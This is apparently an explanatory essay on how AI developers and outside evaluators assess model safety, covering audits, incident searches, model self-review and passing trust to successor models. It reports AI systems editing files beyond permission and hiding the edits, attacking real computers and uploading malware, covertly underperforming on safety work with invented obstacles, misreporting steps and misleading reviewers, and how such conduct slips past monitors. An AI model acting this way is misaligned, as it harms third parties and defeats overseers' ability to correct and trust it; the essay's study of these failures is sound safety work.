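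Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks at the same time. They ran a large automated audit, then a version in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested. They checked whether the model could evade safeguards and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also gave it a week's worth of real requests from staff to Anthropic's coding agents. Security experts tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

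The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. In one case, it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The checks had also produced warnings. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

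The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the project's history.

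Anthropic gave several reasons why the review missed this. Its automated auditor has trouble faking very long working sessions, and the worst behaviours are rare. A small group of testers couldn't reproduce all the ways a whole company would use the model. The deadline also led them to focus on the most obvious failures.

Anthropic's main audit of this model could have missed a behaviour simply because it was rare. The audit had 2,300 sessions, so a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 had only a 21 percent chance of appearing even once. To find it reliably, testers would need many times more sessions, and those sessions would have to resemble real work.

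The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident response plans and repeated decisions about whether to continue. The Mythos Preview case supports this, since monitored use revealed what the review had missed. But monitoring often finds a problem only after the damage is done, as when doctors review an AI's prescriptions after patients have received them. Anthropic's researchers could restart their evaluations, but they couldn't have recalled stolen weights. A company therefore still needs good evidence about the worst outcomes before it lets a model into its systems.

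Anthropic decided to repeat the review for future models. It planned to rehearse the checks on earlier versions and run more of them inside the tools its staff use. In Anthropic's regular audits, the AI investigator can now give the model real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review before internal use, so the practice is now part of the company's formal risk assessment.

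Despite these changes, Anthropic discovered in the summer of 2026 that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since added one. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

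### Claude reviews the assessment

Anthropic has also asked Claude models to review the assessments themselves. Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, and a later system card also included a section for Claude's review.

Mythos 5 did the same for part of the August *Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

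Mythos 5 began by declaring a conflict of interest, as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It was also one of the two main models assessed in this part of the report, which made the conflict more direct. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. The second was that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

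Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time before releasing the report.

The model's criticisms of the draft report are more useful than its praise. A reviewer that favoured Anthropic, or itself, would probably have called the draft candid whether or not it was, but would have been less likely to point out faults that embarrassed the company. Staff could also check the documents to see whether those faults were real. Reviewing a report is therefore a safer use of a new model than judging its own behaviour, because people can confirm the faults it finds even if it is biased.

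The review can't show how much Mythos 5 missed or withheld. Twenty-four minutes is very little time to search a company's records, even for a model that reads quickly. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate by giving the model drafts with known omissions and counting how many it finds. Outsiders also can't judge the dispute about the redacted incident, because they would need to see the incident to know whether the redaction was reasonable.

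### The incident that a search missed

Claude has also helped look for its own misconduct. An outside partner supplied the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-ins. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in which this might have happened and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

The company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. When they scanned them, they found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target.

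Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the search agent hid those transcripts. But its report would have looked the same if there had been nothing more to find, and the mistake was discovered only because somebody had another reason to collect the transcripts.

Anthropic then searched much more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

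This was a better design, because a scan for web addresses doesn't depend on an agent's judgment about where to look, and a person can say exactly what it would miss. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents when it designed the scan.

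Claude also had to recognise an incident when it read one, and a related experiment shows how a monitor can fail to do so. In the worst of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the transcript. Those that read the model's reasoning and looked for sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the attack, because they concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

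People at Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July, when the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Making it clearer that the target was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

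Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A model can therefore judge its own conduct better if it sees the raw evidence without the reasoning that misled it. This method doesn't remove faults that every copy shares, but it takes few resources and Anthropic's monitors could use it.

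*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises a similar concern about another safeguard. Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for misuse immediately after it replies, and reports that this has caught cases that specialised filters missed. Claude understands the conversation better than a small filter does, but if a user has tricked it into helping with something harmful, the same trick may still be working when it checks. O'Shei recommends keeping both the self-check and separate controls that a model can't talk its way past.

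People who review only the conversations a model flags also can't find dangerous ones it missed. When Anthropic discovered that contractors had exchanged about 133 million messages with its models while the biological weapons filters were off, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read all 62 of the others and found no clear misuse.

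### A model too limited to cheat

Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals is the most direct answer to the objection that using a model in its own safety assessment is circular. To corrupt the assessment, a model would have to recognise an opportunity, work out what to change, and do it without leaving suspicious reasoning or actions for people to find. If it can't do all of this reliably, people can use its help even without knowing its goals.

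The argument avoids circularity because it depends on the model's abilities rather than its intentions. People can study those abilities in many ways without the model's cooperation, including by watching it fail at ordinary work. But the argument covers only strategic faults. A model too weak to plan sabotage may make more unintentional mistakes than a stronger one, and somebody still has to check for those.

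Although a model can't fake success at a difficult task, it can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor result on a deception test could therefore mean that the model is weak or that it is good at deception. Training makes sandbagging less likely because it rewards models for succeeding. To hide an ability throughout training, a model would need enough self-control to avoid using it in every setting where it would earn a reward. But the safety argument is meant to rule out models with that much self-control, so assessors need to detect such abilities while they are still developing.

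The August report used a similar argument for Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. It claimed that both models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as complicated reasoning that doesn't appear in their written thoughts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise as tests. Anthropic acknowledged that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes, and that many of its other claims would fail if they were.

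Even if the argument is right about one model, it gets weaker with each more capable successor. The first internal version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at secret tasks and could do much more reasoning without writing it down. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks at that capability level, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

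Showing where a model's abilities end is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of other evidence from Anthropic. By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, an argument based on what models can't do will go out of date about twice as quickly.

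Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment has risen. The rating was very low for Opus 4.6 and still very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. In August, the company raised it to low. When it released its next models, it said the change reflected greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public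 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. This disagreement matters little for a model that can't do much harm. If the next model can do much more, METR will lose its main reason for calling the risk low, and an assessment that it already considers inadequate won't replace that reason.

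### Covertly worse work on safety

A model can also undermine an assessment by not trying very hard. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that staff had noticed its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes secretly abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when helping with safety research.

OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when it presented the work as research into making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

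OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and the company thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The researchers would then at least have known to use a different model. Instead, Astra did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Someone who asks a model to fix a few evaluation programs could not reliably detect a difference between 10 and 16 percent. Researchers would need about 490 graded items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and more if items from the same task tended to succeed or fail together.

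The loss could still be important. Suppose developers have found that a model catches 80 percent of planted bugs in ordinary software. If its success rate fell by the same proportion as Astra's when checking safety tests, it would catch only 50 percent of the bugs in them. Suppose also that, before the check, the developers think there is an 80 percent chance that a test has no bug. If the model reports none, they will raise that estimate to 95 percent, when it should be 89 percent.

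OpenAI's result shows why developers should measure a model's reliability on the kind of safety work they want it to do, with the task described as it will be in practice. It doesn't establish that Astra would do worse at debugging its own evaluations, since that work might not raise the same ethical doubts. The result also limits what the argument from weak capabilities can prove, because Astra needed no long-term plan or secret goal to give researchers worse results by stopping early and offering a plausible excuse.

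### Outside evaluators

A developer can't remove its own interest in the result, so outside evaluators are an important check. Their value depends partly on how much they can see and publish. METR worked under quite different terms in three recent evaluations of Anthropic's models or reports:

| Subject and date | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests of its own over 10 business days | Could review and edit METR's draft, but METR approved the final text |
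| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Could block the review or redact any part of it, but did neither |
| AI's effect on the speed of research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR (2026) received no payment from Anthropic for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, but it depended heavily on the company for evidence. If Anthropic had accidentally given it the wrong benchmark scores, METR might have noticed only large errors. It had access to the model's visible reasoning, which would help it recognise some of the model's attempts to underperform.

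The power to block a review can distort the public record even if a company never uses it. Reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid losing months of work. If a company did block unfavourable reviews, the public would see only the favourable ones and might think that evaluators always agreed with it. Jurkovic and colleagues partly addressed this problem by disclosing the terms. They also said they had made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and had changed no conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

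METR's published criticism is some evidence that these terms haven't silenced it. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report from February and said it didn't adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

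METR had much better access for the November assessment, but most of the evidence it found most informative is missing from the public version. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

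METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. Readers who know something is missing can be more cautious, whereas an undisclosed redaction would make the remaining evidence seem complete. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

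Evaluators can learn more by comparing companies, because a problem that one company has missed may be easier to recognise once they have seen it at another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside human control. METR could examine internal models and their raw reasoning.

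Outside evaluators also need AI tools. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR had more confidence in these results because OpenAI had answered a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depended on both OpenAI's answers and an AI judge.

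METR will face the same difficulty on a larger scale when it investigates the cybersecurity incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, though the two organisations can extend it. Reading the 141,000 transcripts from Anthropic's first search would take 23,500 hours at ten minutes each, and ten minutes would often be far too little because some of the attacks lasted more than a day.

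METR will almost certainly have to let AI models do most of the reading. If it uses Claude, it may miss the same things that Anthropic missed. Another company's model would probably share fewer of Claude's mistakes, but still a fair number. METR can use both models and have people read every transcript on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of those that neither flagged. Only the random sample could reveal an incident that both models overlooked, but if just a handful of such incidents remain among the 141,000 transcripts, the sample would probably contain none of them.

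## Passing trust from one AI model to its successor

If people can't read most of the evidence about a new model, they need help from a model they already trust. The obvious choice is the new model's predecessor, which they may have tested and used for months. It could help assess the new model, which could then help assess the next one. People would have to establish trust in the first model themselves, but later models would do more and more of the assessment.

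*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and then criticises a plan in which Agent N works with human researchers on the alignment of Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that N+1 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys N+1, which then helps assess N+2.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI set out to build an AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. But he thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

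### The argument for small steps

Advocates of the plan compare it with having people continue to supervise everything. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. That is a day's work for 5,000 people, so someone who has to approve it all can't properly review it. Human supervisors also make mistakes and leak secrets. On this view, a developer should hand a job over once the AI is both more capable and more trustworthy than the people it replaces.

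A model's capability is easier to test than its trustworthiness, because a model might behave well only during tests. To test capability, a developer could remove a year of safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model can rediscover the results.

Small steps are meant to make that problem manageable. Suppose people have established that they can rely on a model for three months of research at a time. Several copies of it could work together to check a successor that does six months. The successor's work would be only a little harder than its tests, so a sudden change in its behaviour would be surprising unless it had been pretending during them. The assessors could then concentrate on detecting pretence, instead of predicting how a model will behave on work far harder than anything they have tested.

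People would still check each hand-over. The developer would record everything the older model did, and the model would present its safety argument as a tree of claims, each short enough for a person to check if its stated assumptions are true. People would read a sample. If they wondered whether the model had considered an objection, it would show them where in the records it had done so. They could also plant sabotage in the records to test whether their monitors found it.

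One objection is that some problems need six months of continuous thought, which several three-month efforts can't replace. Advocates accept that this version would be inefficient, but they expect AI researchers to find better methods and think people should concentrate on making the first hand-over safe.

### The arithmetic of ten hand-overs

Suppose that whenever a trustworthy model hands over to a successor, the successor has a 95 percent chance of being trustworthy too. If nobody ever repairs a failure, the chance that the model is still trustworthy after ten hand-overs is:

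0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now suppose an independent check catches four in five failures and the developer repairs them. Only 1 percent of hand-overs then fail without anyone noticing:

(1 − 0.05 × 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Taking smaller steps means taking more of them, so twenty half-sized steps would be safer than ten full ones only if each had less than about a 2.5 percent chance of failing.

The result also depends heavily on how the check behaves over time:

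| Check | Chance the model is trustworthy after ten hand-overs |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Catches 80% of new failures | 90% |
| Catches 80% at the first hand-over, falling steadily to 8% at the tenth | 75% |
| Catches 80% of new failures, and has a fresh 80% chance of catching each old one at every later hand-over | 99% |

The falling rate might be realistic if people do the checking and the models become harder to understand. The last row is probably too optimistic, because a check that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

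All these figures assume that hand-overs are independent, so the chance that one fails doesn't depend on how earlier ones went. In practice, they might all rely on the same testing method. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the method is worthless and every hand-over fails, and that otherwise none does. The chance of ten successes is then 95 percent, even without a check. The first calculation can therefore be too pessimistic when failures share a cause.

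They can also make the second much too optimistic. The check helps only if it catches failures the older model missed. If it misses the same ones, the figure goes back to 60 percent. The check therefore has to be independent of the older model, which is difficult if both are AI models with similar training.

The 95 percent is only an illustration, and measuring the actual rate from experience would be slow. Even if ten hand-overs had all succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. People would also have to know that the ten successes were real.

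### Errors that cancel and faults that copy themselves

A chain of models is more fragile than a chain of calibrations, where random errors partly cancel. If a model does not flag a certain kind of deception as a fault, it may approve a successor with the same blind spot. The fault can then reach the tenth model undiminished, with approval at every step.

The fault may also get worse. Transformer compares the process to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully might become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

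Advocates reply that errors don't have to build up, because a trustworthy model will try to correct them. They compare alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. Suppose each hand-over adds one unit of drift, but the new model first removes half the drift it inherits:

new drift = 0.5 × old drift + 1

The drift never exceeds 2 units, whereas without correction it would reach 10 after ten hand-overs. Correction works well for faults that the models can recognise, but a model won't correct a blind spot copied from its predecessor, because it doesn't see the fault. The advocates suggest using a varied group of models that are likely to go wrong in different ways. They admit they don't know whether alignment behaves like the ball.

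### Who can tell whether the work is good?

Critics object that people who don't know how to align a powerful AI can't recognise good work on the problem. For example, if an organisation runs an essay contest about its own mistakes and the judges always give the prize to an essay saying that everything is fine, a model trained on the judges' decisions will learn to write reassuring essays.

In response, the advocates propose training the model to imitate how careful people improve their opinions, instead of the opinions they have now. Developers could compare how the model responds to new evidence with how the most reasonable people respond. This is a better target, but someone still has to judge whether the model responded well, and that is hardest on the questions where people most need help.

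Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, make the critics' case in the most detail. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no model is scheming. Unlike proving a theorem, some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment is systematically wrong on some of these. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists corrected that mistake through further experiments, but a developer who wrongly approves a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the error.

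They also expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a person's. Training rewards a model for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be those reviewers don't notice. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models also produce far more research than people can read carefully.

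Even if every piece of research is sound, someone still has to combine the results. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is safe, then reads ten papers that each double the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. If they all rest on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would raise the probability only to 67 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

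The two sides also disagree about deception. If a developer finds a model planning to deceive people and trains it until the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned only to hide them. Advocates suggest training against one detector and using another to check whether the deception is gone. This is sensible as long as the detectors have different weaknesses. But if the developer keeps trying new training methods until the second detector finds nothing, the final method may have produced a model that fools both.

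Transformer quotes Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who supports automating alignment research, as warning that AIs capable and empowered enough to help substantially would also be able to disempower humanity, so they would already have to be fairly well aligned. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

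### Why an agent can't prove its successor sound

Having each model prove that the next one is safe might avoid these judgments. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 was an obstacle to their approach.

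Let T be a consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in it. Löb's theorem is:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system like T can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The larger system then proves that T doesn't prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves φ.

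Now imagine an agent that acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, it needs to prove in T, for every action a:

if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T is sound, the agent can't give this proof, even if its successor is an exact copy of itself.

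The obstacle arises only when the older agent must approve the successor's actions in general, before seeing them. If the successor instead submits a proof for each action, the older agent can check the proofs without trusting the successor, but it must then stay involved in every decision. Milawa's first checker could approve a stronger one because it only had to prove that the stronger one accepted no new theorems.

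Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle:

- **A weaker successor.** A system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. In the simplest version, each agent has to reason with a weaker system than its predecessor, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described two endless chains in which no agent's reasoning falls below a set level, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).
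- **A different standard for acting.** The same paper adds a concept called assertibility, which an agent can use instead of relying only on provability. The agent then depends on an extra concept that people have to accept as a good reason to act.
- **Different rules of belief.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem follows from sentences that refer to themselves and three common rules. An agent believes whatever the logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. The proposed logics avoid the theorem, but they have to give up part of this standard picture of a rational agent.
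- **Probability instead of proof.** Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. The cost is that a high probability at each step can still become a low one after many steps.
- **A limited period.** *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a fixed period, which leaves open what the successor does afterwards.

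Developers approve real models by testing them, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out passing trust to a successor. But automatic tests are limited too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject every other proposed update.

The proof uses an update that runs the approval program on itself. The update behaves badly if the program accepts it and well if the program rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Making the program choose partly at random doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A developer can avoid bad updates by rejecting everything, so in practice they have to decide how many good updates to give up.

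If the developer judges updates only by a test of limited length, a program can reliably find updates that improve the test score. However, Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, if a test covers only the first hour of a model's work, each update might look like progress because it fixes one mistake in that hour, even though it introduces two later on.

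### Can a weak model train a strong one?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a version of the problem that researchers could study immediately. They trained a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, to see whether the student could do better than its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

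If the teacher scores 60 percent and the student would have scored 80 percent after training on correct answers, a student that scores 70 percent after training on the teacher's answers has a PGR of 0.5. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap when its only teacher was at the level of GPT-2.

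This can happen because the student already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the teacher's answers help bring that knowledge out. The student also has to avoid learning the teacher's mistakes. In the simplified models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, a student that sees too few of the teacher's answers doesn't learn the task, and one that sees too many also learns the mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds in theory that the student improves at first, then stalls at a limit set by its teacher's bias.

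The difference between random and copied faults matters here too. If a teacher marks a random 20 percent of answers wrongly, a good student can ignore the mistakes because they follow no pattern. If the teacher always rejects correct answers written in an unusual style, the student can learn to reject them too.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one's answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on judging which chat replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

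The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They suspected they had drawn out the strong model's knowledge badly, rather than reached a fundamental limit.

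The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues could recognise the agents' progress only because they had correct answers that the agents couldn't access. People assessing a model smarter than themselves may have no such answers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to a real hand-over. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so this was the sort of small step that advocates have in mind.

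Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten problems significantly worse or led the model to refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on the automated auditing tool Petri, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8.

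This is the best evidence so far that a model can help align a slightly stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also improved its solutions using the same kind of audit that the researchers used for the final score, so the best of 50 attempts probably looks somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten problems and that they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

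In their other experiments, agents running on Opus 4.8 improved smaller models. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plans. Both the reviewer and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were also Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may have missed tricks that it would judge acceptable, so 2.4 percent is better understood as a minimum.

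All these experiments test whether a weaker model can train a stronger one, which is a different task from judging it. A student can use its own knowledge to make up for gaps in its teacher's, but that knowledge doesn't help a judge recognise faults it would otherwise miss. An older model may also raise false alarms about its successor, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' study did when they rejected stronger models' correct answers.

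### Work that people can check

People don't need to trust a model if they can check its answer in another way:

| What the model produces | How people can check it | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Run it through a small proof checker | Whether it proves the right statement |
| A new training method | Train a model with it and use tests that the first model hasn't seen | Whether the tests measure what matters |
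| A report of a fault | Repeat the test or read the original record | How many other faults the model missed |
| A conclusion that a successor is safe | Check parts of the supporting evidence | Whether the evidence is enough, and how much of it shares the same weaknesses |

Older models can already do much of the work in the first three rows. The decision to hand over depends on the last row, which people have no comparable way to check. The rows are also less separate than they look. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an automated search for faults involves many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

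As agents get better at improving scores, choosing the right thing to score matters more. Chen and colleagues are particularly concerned about failures that are too new or too rare to have a test, since agents then have no score to improve. They suggest training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation from the record of earlier ones. They also worry that dangerous behaviour may appear only after days of work. Tests for it would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

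A model can also do poor work on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. A developer therefore needs to know how well the older model judges difficult evidence before relying on its judgment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer but the people supervising the model can't. The developer could also give the model the records of a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that later proved correct. Because the answers are already known in both cases, the developer can count the model's mistakes, including those its supervisors would have accepted.
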